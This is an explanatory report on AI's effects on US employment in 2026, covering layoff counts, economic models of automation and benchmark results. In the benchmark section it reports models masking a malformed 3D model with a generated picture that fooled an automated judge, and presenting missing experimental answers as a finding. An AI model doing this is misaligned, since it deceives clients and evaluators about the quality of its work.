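| Men, least exposed fifth | +2.7% | +1.1% |

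Employment in the occupations most exposed to AI fell faster than before. But it also weakened in the least exposed ones, especially for women, so the gap between them grew more slowly than its average pace since 2022. AI is unlikely to have caused a decline in jobs it can hardly do, and a general lack of openings would explain it better. However, the least exposed fifth of occupations has only 6.4% of the sample's jobs.

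If automation were spreading, the gap should also start to appear among older workers. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab sees faint signs of this among workers up to age 34. Ageing could explain part of it, because someone who was 24 and could not find an AI-exposed job in 2023 was 27 by 2026 and may still not have one.

National figures show no sustained rise in unemployment. The rate fell from 4.1% in October 2026 to 4.0% in November, according to *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* (Rainey, 2026), but only because about 178,000 people left the labour force. Employers cut 6,000 jobs in November, when analysts had expected them to add about 90,000.

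The labour force has shrunk by 1 million in a year. Money Tracker Daily's *Jobs Report* (2026) puts the number of unemployed at 6.9 million. If the 1 million who left were all still looking for work, the unemployment rate would be about 4.6%. The true effect is probably smaller, since retirement and lower immigration also reduce the labour force. The job losses by industry in November are not evidence of an AI effect either. Leisure and hospitality lost the most jobs, at 31,000, and much of that work is cooking, cleaning and serving customers in person.

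## What layoffs blamed on AI can show about future ones

When a company first cuts jobs and blames AI, that is weak evidence that more cuts are coming. The first round would look much the same whether automation is one-off or sustained, and the company may have had other reasons for it. Later rounds would be better evidence, especially if the same companies cut again when AI becomes able to do more of their work.

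### What employers have announced

The most widely quoted figures come from Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a Chicago firm that employers hire to help laid-off staff find new jobs. It has tracked AI as a separate reason for job cuts since 2023. Human Resources Director's *AI job cuts near 21,000, the highest monthly total since May* (2026) reports that American employers named AI as a reason for 20,992 cuts in November 2026, or 28% of that month's total. They named it for 142,393 cuts in the first eleven months of 2026, compared with 54,694 a year earlier. About two-thirds of the 214,218 cuts attributed to AI since 2023 therefore came in 2026.

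The table combines the firm's monthly figures for 2026. Those for February and September follow by subtraction from its running totals.

| Month | Cuts blamed on AI | All announced cuts | AI's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 7,624 | 108,435 | 7% |
| February | 4,680 | 48,307 | 10% |
| March | 15,341 | 60,620 | 25% |
| April | 21,490 | 83,387 | 26% |
| May | 38,579 | 97,006 | 40% |
| June | 14,029 | 45,849 | 31% |
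| July | 10,970 | 33,429 | 33% |
| August | 3,462 | 52,881 | 7% |
| September | 3,961 | 43,281 | 9% |
| October | 1,265 | 43,994 | 3% |
| November | 20,992 | 75,321 | 28% |

Forecasts based on a few of these months could have varied widely depending on which months were used. Cuts blamed on AI more than doubled between March and May, fell by 97% between May and October, and then rose more than sixteenfold in a month. They were just as uneven the previous year. The firm's *Challenger Report October 2025* (2025) lists 31,039 such cuts for that month, more than half the total for the year, and its *Challenger Report December 2025* (2026) lists 142 for December.

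The figures vary widely from month to month because a few large announcements can make up most of a month's total. In November the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble (P&G) said it would cut its product-supply workforce by 20 to 30% by 2030, and the insurer Allstate also announced cuts. Both named AI as a factor. *Challenger Report* (Blumenfeld, 2026) gives 15,790 cuts for Ohio, where P&G has its headquarters, up from 1,380 a year earlier. Insurers announced 5,711 cuts, their highest monthly total on record. P&G and Allstate may therefore account for most of November's 20,992.

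Total announced cuts fell while cuts blamed on AI increased. Employers announced 692,510 cuts in the first eleven months of 2026, 41% fewer than in the same period of 2025. Much of the drop is due to the federal government, which cut a huge number of jobs in 2025. Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Challenger Report August 2026* (2026) shows that cuts in the first eight months were also down 41%, but only 15% excluding government cuts. AI has clearly not caused a general wave of layoffs. It could still have caused the cuts attributed to it if other reasons for layoffs became less common at the same time.

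Employers also announced plans to hire 678,188 people, 36% more than a year earlier. But about 72% of the planned jobs were seasonal, leaving only about 191,000 that were not.

Even the total of 142,393 cuts blamed on AI is small for an economy the size of America's. Goldman Sachs puts the number of jobs destroyed in a normal year at about 29 million, so the cuts equal about half a percent of the jobs that would disappear in eleven months anyway. Weekly claims for unemployment benefits stood at 181,000 in early December, when the November figures came out, which was the lowest level since 1969, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *P&G and Allstate tie job cuts to AI* (2026).

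### How the count works

Challenger records the reasons employers give for layoffs but does not verify them. It also counts all the jobs in a plan in the month the employer announces it. If a company says it will cut 12,000 jobs over four years, that month's total rises by 12,000, though only about 250 jobs a month would disappear. P&G's plan probably inflated the November figure in this way.

Some announced job cuts do not put anyone out of work. CME Group (2025), which runs financial exchanges, notes that the announcements can include vacant positions and abandoned hiring plans, and that employers sometimes do not carry out the cuts.

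The count also records only one reason for each cut, so the figures for each reason in the August report add up exactly to the total. But employers often give several reasons. CBS News' *Layoffs jumped in January as companies pull back on hiring* (2026), for instance, reported that in January the chemical manufacturer Dow and the social media company Pinterest blamed AI for only part of their layoffs. The count does not measure how much AI contributed to a decision with several causes.

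The growth in layoffs blamed on AI depends heavily on which categories are counted. In the first eight months of 2025, employers attributed 10,375 cuts to AI and another 20,219 to "technological updates", which included automation and possibly AI, according to the firm's *Challenger Report August 2025* (2025). In the same months of 2026, they attributed 116,175 to AI and only 1,365 to technological updates. Cuts attributed to AI grew elevenfold, but the total for both categories grew just under fourfold. Some of the apparent surge may therefore come from a change in how employers, or Challenger, label the same kind of cut.

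The Challenger count also leaves out job losses that are not announced. CME Group (2026) cautions that the count can miss small batches of layoffs and does not distinguish layoffs from jobs that disappear when people leave. A company that stops recruiting does not appear in the count. Verdict, a technology news site, reports that the accounting firms Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC have cut graduate hiring as AI takes over routine tasks. The count is therefore a poor measure of the fall in hiring of young people, which is the effect with the best evidence.

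### Reasons to doubt that AI caused the cuts

A company can blame AI for job cuts before AI has taken over any work. Verdict reports that in a December 2025 Harvard Business Review survey of more than 1,000 executives, 60% of companies had already reduced staff in anticipation of AI's impact. These cuts reflect what executives expect AI to do, which may be more than it can do now.

Cutting jobs before AI can replace them can make sustained automation look like a one-off. Suppose a company expects AI to replace ten of its support staff in each of the next three years. It could cut ten jobs each year, or cut all 30 in the first year. In the second case, an observer in the third year would think the losses had ended long ago. But if AI does not improve as expected, the company will be short of staff, and it will have cut the 30 jobs because of a bad forecast rather than automation.

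Some employers may also use AI as a cover for ordinary cost-cutting. Blaming AI lets a chief executive present layoffs as progress instead of admitting to a problem such as weak sales. Investors sometimes reward companies for turning to AI. In an extreme example from CBS News' *AI emerges as a top cause of layoffs*, shares in the shoe company Allbirds rose about 600% after it announced it was turning to AI. This gives companies a motive to exaggerate AI's role, although it does not show how many do.

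Economists who have looked for signs that AI is replacing workers on a large scale have mostly not found them. Oxford Economics' *Evidence of an AI-driven shakeup of job markets is patchy* (2026) argued in January that such replacement should make output per worker grow faster, which in general had not happened. Elena Magrini, an economist at the labour-data company Lightcast, made a similar point about employment in Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026). The article suggests judging individual announcements by whether the company can name the work that AI will change. Outsiders can check an insurer's statement that software now reads its claim forms, but a layoff explained only as part of becoming "AI-first" looks much more like ordinary cost-cutting.

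Challenger's own *Job Cut Announcement Report* (2026) said in January that it was difficult to tell how much AI was affecting layoffs. In May, the worst month of the year for cuts blamed on AI, the firm's chief revenue officer, Andy Challenger, said that AI was not yet the "jobpocalypse" some had predicted, according to Supply & Demand Chain Executive's *AI Drives Highest Job Cuts in Technology Sector Since August 2024* (2026). He thought AI would certainly change the workforce and that the only question was how fast.

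Rehiring is stronger evidence against an employer's explanation, because a company that needs people again for the same work had not really automated it. Ford's return to veteran engineers is one example. By December 2026 the business press was covering the costs of rehiring after AI layoffs. International Business Times, for example, published *Nearly 700,000 US Job Cuts Were Announced In 2026* (2026) with a link to an article about those costs. Cases of rehiring show that some companies cut too far, but not how many, and the total of 214,218 is not reduced when a company reverses its cuts.

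### Reasons to take the cuts seriously

For most of 2026, the companies that blamed layoffs on AI were mainly in technology. Many of them sell AI or want investors to see them as leaders in it, so they have an obvious reason to advertise how much work it does for them. P&G, which sells detergent and nappies, may also want to impress investors, but it has no AI product to promote. Andy Challenger considered this spread beyond technology the main change in November, when consumer goods makers and insurers tied AI to long-term plans for organising work.

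Long-term plans are harder to dismiss as a cover for a bad quarter, because a company that urgently needs to save money has little reason to spread its cuts over four years. P&G's plan also concerns one part of the business, its product-supply workforce. But CFi.CN's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026), a Chinese report on the November figures, says the cuts will be made through automation, which can include robots and other machinery, so some of these jobs may disappear for the same reasons that factory jobs have been disappearing for decades.

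Official employment figures support insurers' announcements that they are cutting jobs, but do not show that AI is the reason. *Payrolls stall in November as insurers cut jobs* (Sellers, 2026) reports that the industry lost jobs in November for the thirteenth month in a row, so the decline began about a year before the record announcements. Insurers announced few cuts for much of that time, including only 77 in August 2026, so they probably shed many of the jobs through small layoffs or by not replacing people who left.

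The spread to new industries makes it more likely that AI is really replacing some work. It is much weaker evidence that automation will be sustained, because one-off automation also spreads from early adopters to late ones. P&G's plan could also be a single round of cuts carried out slowly. It would be evidence of sustained automation if P&G reached its target and then set a higher one because AI could do more.

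### Why a second wave is better evidence than a first

If sustained and one-off automation both begin with layoffs, a first wave of layoffs doesn't show which kind an industry faces. Suppose 100 industries have adopted AI. Automation will be sustained in 50 of them and one-off in the other 50, but nobody knows which are which. If all 100 have a first wave of layoffs, the chance that any one of them faces sustained automation is still 50%.

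Now suppose that a second wave of layoffs follows at the same companies in 60% of the industries with sustained automation, but in only 20% of the others. The 20% is above zero because a company may carry out a single reorganisation in two steps. A second wave then occurs in 30 industries with sustained automation and 10 without it, so a second wave raises the chance of sustained automation to 30 in 40, or 75%.

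The general rule is

odds after = odds before × (chance of the evidence if automation is sustained ÷ chance of the evidence if it is one-off).

Here the odds start at 1 to 1. The first wave leaves them unchanged, and the second multiplies them by 60/20, or 3, making them 3 to 1. If there were no second wave, the odds would instead be multiplied by 40/80, and the chance would fall from 50% to 33%. If the first wave were slightly more likely under sustained automation, say 90% against 85%, it alone would raise the chance only to about 51%.

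The 60% and 20% are assumptions, and they refer to cuts that AI really caused. A second wave is weaker evidence of sustained automation if companies falsely blame AI for some cuts. Suppose companies in half of the industries with no real second wave cut staff again for other reasons and blame AI. An observer relying on company announcements would see a second wave in 40 of the industries with sustained automation (30 real and 10 false) and in 30 of the others (10 real and 20 false). An industry that appeared to have a second wave would then have a 57% chance of sustained automation (40 in 70), instead of 75%.

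Several announcements can also share a cause. If ten insurers cut staff in the same month because investors have started to expect cuts, their ten announcements provide little more evidence than one would.

### What would tell the two apart

Repeat cuts are one of several observations that would help.

| Observation | If automation is one-off | If automation is sustained |
|---|---|---|
| The same companies cut again because of AI | Uncommon once they have adopted the tools | Common, as AI takes over more of their work |
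| Cuts move up to more senior staff | Cuts stay within the work AI could already do | Cuts reach more experienced people as AI learns harder work |
| Companies do not rehire for the same work | Expected | Expected |
| Cuts follow new AI abilities | New abilities have little effect on jobs | Cuts appear in work that AI has just become able to do |

Some companies have made repeat cuts, but the role of AI in them is unclear. Amazon cited AI in layoffs in 2025, according to Verdict. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported layoffs at both Amazon and the delivery company UPS that October. In January 2026, Amazon announced 16,000 more cuts and UPS announced up to 30,000. Yet Challenger attributed only 7,624 of January's cuts to AI, so it cannot have counted most of Amazon's among them. It attributed 30,784 cuts to lost contracts, probably including those at UPS.

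P&G does not fit the pattern any better. Its November plan followed another announcement in August, when it and Estée Lauder drove 10,057 cuts in consumer products. Only 3,462 cuts across all industries were blamed on AI that month, so AI was not the stated reason for most of the consumer-products cuts. CFi.CN writes that technology companies including Block, Snap and Atlassian announced large AI-related layoffs several times in 2026, but this could mean one round at each company. None of these examples is a clear case of the second wave in the arithmetic, so they do not justify moving from 50% to 75%.

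The announcements show little about the seniority of the workers affected, because Challenger sorts cuts by industry, place and reason. The payroll data on workers up to age 34 are more useful for studying seniority, but still ambiguous.

A lack of rehiring would show that the cuts were due to automation. The other three observations rely on that assumption, and Ford's experience is a reason not to take it for granted. A lack of rehiring would not by itself show which of the two kinds of automation had occurred, since machines keep the work they take over in both. A proper test would follow the same companies for several years to see whom they hire.

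Nobody has yet shown that layoffs follow new AI abilities. The monthly totals do not track them closely, since the cuts attributed to AI fell by 97% between May and October although AI did not become less capable. But a company may need a year or more to reorganise around a new system, so its layoffs could reflect abilities AI gained much earlier. Researchers would learn more from comparing similar jobs. For example, if a new model could settle complicated insurance claims and earlier ones could settle only simple ones, sustained automation would lead insurers, over the next year or two, to cut the staff who settle complicated claims more than staff whose work the new model still could not do.

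## Will new kinds of work stay with people?

Even if later layoffs show that automation is sustained, people as a whole need not run out of work, because new tasks could keep appearing that they do better or more cheaply than AI. Economists' models of this possibility give very different results, mostly because they make different assumptions about what machines will eventually be able to do.

### A race between automation and new tasks

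In *The Race between Man and Machine*, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2018) assume that inventors keep creating tasks that people do better than machines. In the simplest version of their model, labour's share of national income equals the share of tasks that people do.

Suppose an economy has 100 tasks and people do 60 of them. Each year machines take over two of people's tasks, while two new tasks for people replace two old ones that machines were doing. People still do 60 tasks and earn 60% of income. If output grows by 2% a year, their total pay also grows by 2%.

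Now suppose only one new task appears each year, so people lose one task a year on balance. The table shows how their total pay changes if output still grows by 2%.

| Year | Output | Total pay with two new tasks a year | Total pay with one new task a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 60 | 60 |
| 10 | 122 | 73 | 61 |
| 20 | 149 | 89 | 59 |
| 30 | 181 | 109 | 54 |
| 40 | 221 | 132 | 44 |

For about twenty years, growth makes up for the shrinking share, and total pay hardly changes. After that, total pay falls, and by year 60 people have no tasks left. The example probably overstates the second economy's growth slightly, because new tasks also raise productivity.

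In the 2018 model, automation partly limits itself by making it cheaper to produce things with labour. Firms then gain less from automating further and more from inventing tasks that use people. If capital is cheap enough compared with labour, this limit fails and firms end up automating everything. In a short summary of the paper for MIT, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2018) accept that nothing guarantees new tasks will keep pace with automation.

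The important comparison is between how fast automation displaces workers and how fast new tasks create work for them. Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate that between 1947 and 1987, displacement reduced American labour demand by 0.48% a year and new tasks raised it by 0.47%. Between 1987 and 2017, the estimates were 0.70% and 0.35%, so new tasks were failing to keep up with displacement well before generative AI arrived.

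These estimates are indirect. When labour's share of an industry's income falls by more than wages and the cost of capital can explain, researchers count the difference as displacement, and they count an unexplained rise as new tasks. Weaker unions could also lower labour's share, and that fall would be mistaken for the effect of automation.

### Whether human tasks run out

Korinek objects that machines will learn the new tasks too. Korinek and Suh (2024) model this objection in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* by breaking work into much smaller pieces than usual. They treat new jobs as new combinations of old pieces. For example, prompt engineering, the job of writing instructions for AI, involves deciding what you want, writing a draft, reading the result and judging whether to try again. People did all of this before generative AI existed. If machines can do every piece, they can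 do a new job as soon as it appears.

Korinek and Suh rank the tasks that make up human work by complexity, which they would measure by the computing power a machine needs to do each one. As computing power grows, machines can do more complex tasks. If there is a limit to how complex human tasks can be, machines can eventually do all of them, but if there is no limit, some work always remains for people.

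If there is a limit, wages can rise for a long time before they fall. While machines can do only some tasks, automating another one makes use of plentiful capital, and the work people still do becomes more valuable. Later, labour stops being scarce because all the workers crowd into the few remaining tasks. In one of the paper's examples, an economy has ten times as much capital as labour. Wages climb steeply, with no earlier decline, until machines do about 80% of tasks, then drop by about 85% before machines reach 91%.

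After the collapse, a worker earns only what it would cost to have a machine do the same work. With the settings Korinek and Suh use for their main scenarios, that is a little over a third of the starting wage.

If human tasks have no limit, the outcome depends on a race between automation and investment. Wages keep growing in the long run only if

λg < (A − ρ − δ) / η.

The left side is the rate at which the share of tasks reserved for people shrinks each year. The right side is the long-run growth rate of capital, which depends on how much a unit of capital produces (A), how impatient people are to spend (ρ), how fast capital wears out (δ) and how strongly people prefer steady spending over time (η). Automation pushes workers into fewer tasks, which lowers the value of their labor, while investment gives them more machines to work with, which raises it. Wages grow if the effect of investment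 is larger.

In the paper's calibration the right side is (0.5 − 0.04 − 0.1) / 2, or 18% a year.

| Tasks left to people shrink by | Long-run wage growth |
|---|---|
| 1% a year | 2% a year |
| 9% a year | 18% a year |
| 15% a year | 6% a year |
| More than 18% a year | None, after a collapse |

Faster automation is good for workers as long as the tasks left to people shrink by no more than 9% a year, because it makes the economy more productive. The 18% threshold, above which wages collapse, offers little reassurance, because capital can grow that fast in the model only when machines do nearly all the work, including producing more machines. If capital could grow by only 4% a year, the threshold would fall to 4%.

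Korinek and Suh also simulate two scenarios with a limit on the complexity of human tasks. If machines can do everything within 20 years, wages grow slightly and then collapse before the last task is automated. If it takes five years, wages collapse after about three. In another scenario, AI automates many tasks quickly but leaves a long tail of harder ones. Wages collapse at first, then start growing again around year nine, once investment has caught up. This is the closest of their scenarios to one-off automation, though slower automation continues afterwards. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024), a later overview of the same scenarios, attributes the differences to the complexity of human tasks and the speed of AI progress.

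Korinek and Suh extend their model in two ways, with opposite effects on wages. If a resource in fixed supply, such as land or minerals, earns a tenth of income, wages peak after about ten years even when human tasks have no limit, and labour stops being scarce after about 25. If AI also speeds up research, wages can recover and keep growing even after machines have taken over most work. They think both effects are likely to matter but do not combine them in one model.

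To apply any of this, researchers would need to know how fast the share of work that machines can't do is shrinking. Nobody has listed the small pieces in the model, let alone ranked them. Scoring the same occupations for exposure every year would be a rough substitute.

### Pay when machines can do all essential work

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, assumes the end point of the pessimistic scenarios, in which machines can do any work given enough computing power, and computing power keeps growing. Restrepo, who joined an economic advisory council at Anthropic in May 2025, distinguishes "bottleneck" work, such as producing energy and food, which must increase for the economy to keep growing, from "supplementary" work, such as crafts, hospitality and perhaps academic economics, which need not.

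Machines eventually do all bottleneck work, sometimes alongside people. Some supplementary work stays with people because computing power is more useful elsewhere. As Fortune (2026) summarised it, most of what people do for a living isn't important enough to automate.

People in this model keep working, but their pay stops keeping up with economic growth. No employer will pay a worker more than the cost of the computing power that could do the same job, and that ceiling does not rise as output grows. Suppose workers earn 60 out of a total income of 100. If total income grows to 1,000 and their pay reaches a ceiling of 80, their share falls from 60% to 8%, and it approaches zero with further growth.

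Total pay still ends up no lower than it was before AI. Restrepo reasons that a group of workers could always set up a separate economy without AI and earn what they used to earn, so a competitive market has to pay them at least that much. This protects workers as a group, but some individuals could still lose. It also assumes that only labour and computing power are scarce. A farm without AI would need land and energy, and might have to outbid data centres for both. Restrepo accepts that the argument fails if such resources are scarce, but expects AI to increase their supply.

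Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, raise a more serious problem. Restrepo compares full automation with no automation, but today's workers already benefit from partial automation and could lose if it became full. In Korinek and Suh's basic model, with a fixed amount of capital, wages are the same at both extremes and higher in between. Pay could therefore fall far below its present level even if Restrepo's comparison is right.

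The key quantity in Restrepo's model is the cost of the computing power needed to replace an hour of someone's work, which is still high for some tasks. Thompson and colleagues cite a 2024 study of tasks that computer vision could already do. It estimated that for some of them, employing people would remain cheaper for decades, even if the cost of automation halved every year. Thompson and colleagues also doubt that computing power can keep growing as fast as it has.

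The cost of computing power also affects how suddenly pay changes. If computing power is scarce, firms automate gradually and workers have time to move. Pay in an occupation can drop at once if computing power is plentiful and AI suddenly learns the last task that only people could do.

### Comparative advantage and a living wage

An old argument from trade theory suggests that people will always have something useful to do. The principle of comparative advantage, associated with the economist David Ricardo, holds that someone who is worse at everything can still help by doing what they are least bad at, because this frees the better producer for other work. Benzell and Fradkin, in *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, discuss a version in which AI is to people as people are to ants. Trade could still be worthwhile, because AI cannot spend the same time on two things.

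Suppose that in an hour an AI server can draft 60 contracts or answer 30 customer calls, while a person can draft one contract or answer three calls. The server is faster at both, but a person who spends the hour answering three calls frees six minutes of server time, enough to draft six more contracts. Hiring the person makes sense as long as those six minutes are worth more than the person's wage for the hour.

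If the server costs $600 an hour to rent, six minutes cost $60, so an employer would pay the person up to $60 an hour. If servers become so plentiful that the rent falls to $30 an hour, the person's comparative advantage is still in answering calls. But six minutes of server time now cost $3, so nobody will pay a person more than $3 an hour. If food and housing still require $12 an hour, the person will have work but won't be able to live on the wages.

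Restrepo explains that if demand for both services keeps growing, servers will eventually answer calls as well as handle contracts, because the number of servers keeps growing while the number of people does not. The cost of using servers then sets the price of a call, so people cannot charge more by specialising in calls.

Even the $3 job might not exist. If supervising a person costs an employer $4 an hour, hiring that person loses money. Amodei makes this point about the trouble of dealing with people. A minimum wage above $3 would also rule the job out. People who would otherwise have had low-paid jobs would then be counted as unemployed.

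An optimist might reply that cheap servers make other things cheap too. If everything the person buys also became 20 times cheaper, $3 would buy as much as $60 did. Such a drop is plausible for legal advice but less so for a city flat, because land is scarce. Comparative advantage keeps people useful, but whether they can support themselves depends on the cost of AI labour compared with the cost of living.

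### When AI systems compete for vacancies

These long-run models assume that anyone willing to accept the going wage finds work. In Fofanah's simulation, AI systems compete with people for job openings, and the effect on unemployment depends on how strongly demand responds to price. In the main case, a 1% price cut raises a firm's sales by 2%, and AI adds 4.1 percentage points to unemployment. AI adds 7.2 points if the same cut raises sales by 1.5%, and 0.3 points if it raises them by 8%.

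Unemployment depends mostly on whether firms can grow. When Fofanah stopped firms from adding positions, unemployment rose by 23.7 percentage points. The basic model in *The AI Layoff Trap* also leaves out firms' ability to add positions.

Growth also explains the simulation's most surprising result, that cheaper AI displaces fewer people:

| Cost of AI, as a share of the human wage | Extra unemployment, points | Positions at all firms | People dismissed |
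|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 4.1 | 312 | 22 |
| 80% | 7.0 | 297 | 22 |
| 90% | 7.5 | 290 | 0 |
| 100% | 9.2 | 277 | 0 |

When AI costs less than people, firms have a reason to dismiss people, but they can also open more positions, and people get some of these. When AI costs the same, firms grow less, and AI systems still get many of the openings because each one applies to several firms in every period, while a person typically applies to about one.

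Acemoglu and Restrepo make a related argument about what they call "so-so technologies", such as automated customer service. A machine that is barely cheaper than the worker it replaces removes a job without lowering costs much, so it generates little extra demand to create another. By this reasoning, mediocre AI could be worse for employment than very good AI, at least while people still have other tasks to move to.

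There are good reasons not to rely on the result for cheap AI. In the simulation, the supply of AI applicants is unlimited whatever they cost. A real employer would have to choose to buy the software, and has little reason to do so if it costs as much as a person and works no better. Fofanah found that cutting AI's applications to one per period hardly changed the result when AI cost the same as a person, but the AI systems still apply in every period and never hold out for better pay. The simulation also doesn't test AI that costs less than 70% of the human wage, while Amodei and Korinek worry about AI that costs far less.

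The demand figures may also be too favourable. One firm can attract its rivals' customers by cutting its price, but firms cannot all do so at once, so demand for a whole industry usually responds less to price cuts. Montes-Rojas and colleagues find that, in a model of a Latin American economy, cheaper AI expands formal employment if it makes workers more useful and weakens demand for workers if it replaces them.

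### Work that customers want a person to do

The ceiling on pay assumes that a machine can replace a person at some price. Thompson and colleagues doubt this for athletes, because much of what spectators pay to see is human effort and achievement, so a faster robot would not be a substitute. Korinek and Suh discuss "nostalgic jobs", such as priest, judge and lawmaker, which a society might reserve for people even if machines could do them.

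Such work could support wages even if machines did everything else. Suppose workers now earn $60 of every $100 of income, and automation makes the economy four times as large. If customers spend 20% of the new $400 on services they will accept only from a person, and all of that goes to the people providing them, workers earn $80. At 10%, they earn $40, and at 15%, they earn the same $60 as before. These earnings keep growing with the economy, unlike pay under Restrepo's ceiling.

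Thompson and colleagues note that as people get richer, they spend a larger share of their income on healthcare, education and entertainment. This fits Imas's expectation that human contact will become more valuable. But people buy healthcare mainly to get well, so they might accept it from a machine.

Restrepo supports this objection with the example of an AI therapist that matches the best in the world, knows the patient perfectly and is available at any hour. He suggests that few people would insist on a human instead, and that even fewer would keep a sick child from a better AI doctor because it lacked "the human touch". Korinek and Suh similarly suggest that if AI judges proved much fairer than human ones, it could become hard to defend leaving verdicts to people. Robots might also become so lifelike that customers could not tell them from people.

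Governments could reserve jobs for people by law, but the economic losses would grow over time. Korinek and Suh simulate a government that slows automation to make wages grow as fast as possible. Wages keep rising instead of collapsing. The economy loses little output at first, but eventually loses almost everything that full automation could have produced.

The preference for people is most secure where the person is part of what the customer is buying, as in sport, live music or worship. These fields employ few people today, and the most popular performers take much of the money. Nursing and teaching employ many more, but it is uncertain how strong the preference is in those jobs. Measuring it means finding out how much extra customers will pay for a person when a machine offers the same quality. Surveys are a poor guide because most people have never had to make that choice.

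## How fast AI is improving, and what forecasters expect for jobs

Automation will continue only if AI keeps gaining abilities. It has gained them quickly so far, although the pace varies widely by measure. In the most detailed recent survey, economists thought substantial further progress by 2030 was more likely than not, but they expected only modest changes in employment.

### Three measures of progress

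GDPval tests AI on tasks from the nine sectors that contribute most to American output. The tasks come from the work of professionals with an average of 14 years' experience (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025, *GDPval*). In one, an account manager at a medical equipment company has to prepare a price quotation that meets World Health Organization standards. The best model equalled or beat professionals 74% of the time in February 2026, according to Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, and GPT-5.4 did so 83% of the time in March. OpenAI reported no GDPval result for a later model, GPT-6 Astra (EconoTimes, 2026), so 83% probably understates what AI can do on these tasks now.

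The Remote Labor Index tests AI on whole projects that freelancers had sold to clients, such as ring designs, floor plans and animated advertisements. It contains 240 projects from 23 fields, worth more than $140,000 in total, according to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*. The median project took a person about 11.5 hours, according to Scale AI, which runs the test with the Center for AI Safety. Human judges decide whether a client would find the AI's work at least as good as the freelancer's.

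*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) introduced the test in October 2025, when the best AI system passed on 2.5% of projects (6 of 240). By March 2026 the best score was about 4% (10 projects). The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports a score of 15.8% (38 projects) for Anthropic's Fable 5. The newsletter Import AI (2026) covered the increase in July and gave the figure as 16.1%.

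Some of the increase comes from better testing conditions. Early systems had one hour per project and little of the relevant software. Newer ones had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications and a second AI agent to criticise the first one's work. But Fable 5 scored almost twice as high as Opus 4.8, which had the same tools but a smaller budget, so better conditions are unlikely to explain the whole rise.

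The testers let Fable 5 spend up to $150 on each project. If it spent the full amount every time, each acceptable result would cost about $950 (150/0.158), while clients had paid freelancers about $600 on average. The true figure is lower because most projects finished within the limit, but neither figure for Fable 5 includes the cost of finding the acceptable results. In one architecture project, GPT-5.5 made a malformed 3D model and added an attractive picture from an image generator that hid the flaws. An automated judge that the testers built to save labour passed almost three times as many of GPT-5.5's projects as the human judges did.

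The third measure, the Epoch Capabilities Index, combines many benchmarks into one scale. The best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024, and Epoch AI's November newsletter reported that Claude Fable 5.2 had beaten that trend with a record 174. Progress differs by field. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, gives GPT-6 Astra 170 for mathematics but 164 for software, a gap equal to about five months of progress at the usual pace. The index so far shows no slowdown in AI progress, but it doesn't measure how much more of an accountant's work a model can do after gaining 14 points.

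### How AI can do well on tasks and badly on projects

AI models can score well on average without producing any work that is good enough to use. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave AI models tasks that Epoch AI staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research. The best two models met 65% of the criteria on average, but a manager would have rejected or sent back the work on every task. For example, GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment with a limit so low that 22% of the runs could not produce an answer, then reported the missing answers as a finding about the models it was testing.

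In November, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* advertised "professional outputs that match industry standards". Hong (2026) tested GPT-6.2 Astra and five other models on Epoch's tasks in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, and none met the standard for employees.

Accumulated errors are another possible explanation, but the data do not support them as the main reason for the difference. On the Remote Labor Index, AI does no worse on projects that take people longer. The arithmetic happens to match the two benchmarks well, since AI that gets each of ten steps right 83% of the time completes the whole project correctly only 16% of the time (0.83¹⁰).

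The kind of work probably matters more. GDPval consists mostly of research and writing, while the Remote Labor Index consists mostly of visual and audio work, which requires AI to operate design software. AI still can't do some things that a professional does quickly, such as transcribing music, but it can take minutes to finish some coding and digital art that would take a person hours.

Both tests are also simpler than a job. Brand and Burnham point out that the AI gets one complete set of instructions, with no client who changes their mind and no company policies to remember. They think even a perfect score would mean that workers delegate and check more, not that AI could replace them.

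The Epoch tasks suggest that steady progress in AI could have little effect on a job for years and then a large one. A model that meets 65% of the criteria for a task saves some time, but someone still has to correct its work. Once it reliably meets all of them, the employer can hand the task over. Hong and colleagues dropped basic chart-making from their test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first attempt, and Epoch has partly automated that step.

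### Sudden waves or a rising tide

Thompson's comparison of AI to a rising tide comes from research he did with colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two ways AI might take over work. In a wave, AI nearly always succeeds at tasks below a certain length and nearly always fails at longer ones, and each new model moves the boundary. Workers whose tasks are just beyond the boundary see AI go from useless to competent in a short time. Earlier tests by METR, mostly on software, found this kind of steep drop in success as tasks got longer. In a tide, AI does long tasks almost as well as short ones, and each new model does all of them somewhat better.

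To find out which is happening, the researchers took task descriptions from O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations, and kept those for which GPT-4 estimated that a language model could save at least 10% of a worker's time. They produced more than 12,000 examples of over 6,000 tasks and gave each example to five of 41 AI models. People with experience of the work rated the answers from 1 to 9, based on how they thought a manager would judge them. A 1 meant that the answer had to be redone from scratch, a 4 to 6 that it was useful after editing, a 7 that it was just good enough to use unedited, an 8 that it was as good as an average worker's, and a 9 that it was better.

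Across all the models, 60% of answers scored at least 7, about 50% scored at least 8, and 27% scored 9. Task length made little difference. When a task takes ten times as long, the odds of a usable answer fall by about 24%, so a 60% success rate on one-hour tasks would fall to about 53% on ten-hour tasks. Newer models improved on short and long tasks by similar amounts, and Mertens and colleagues conclude that AI is advancing as a tide.

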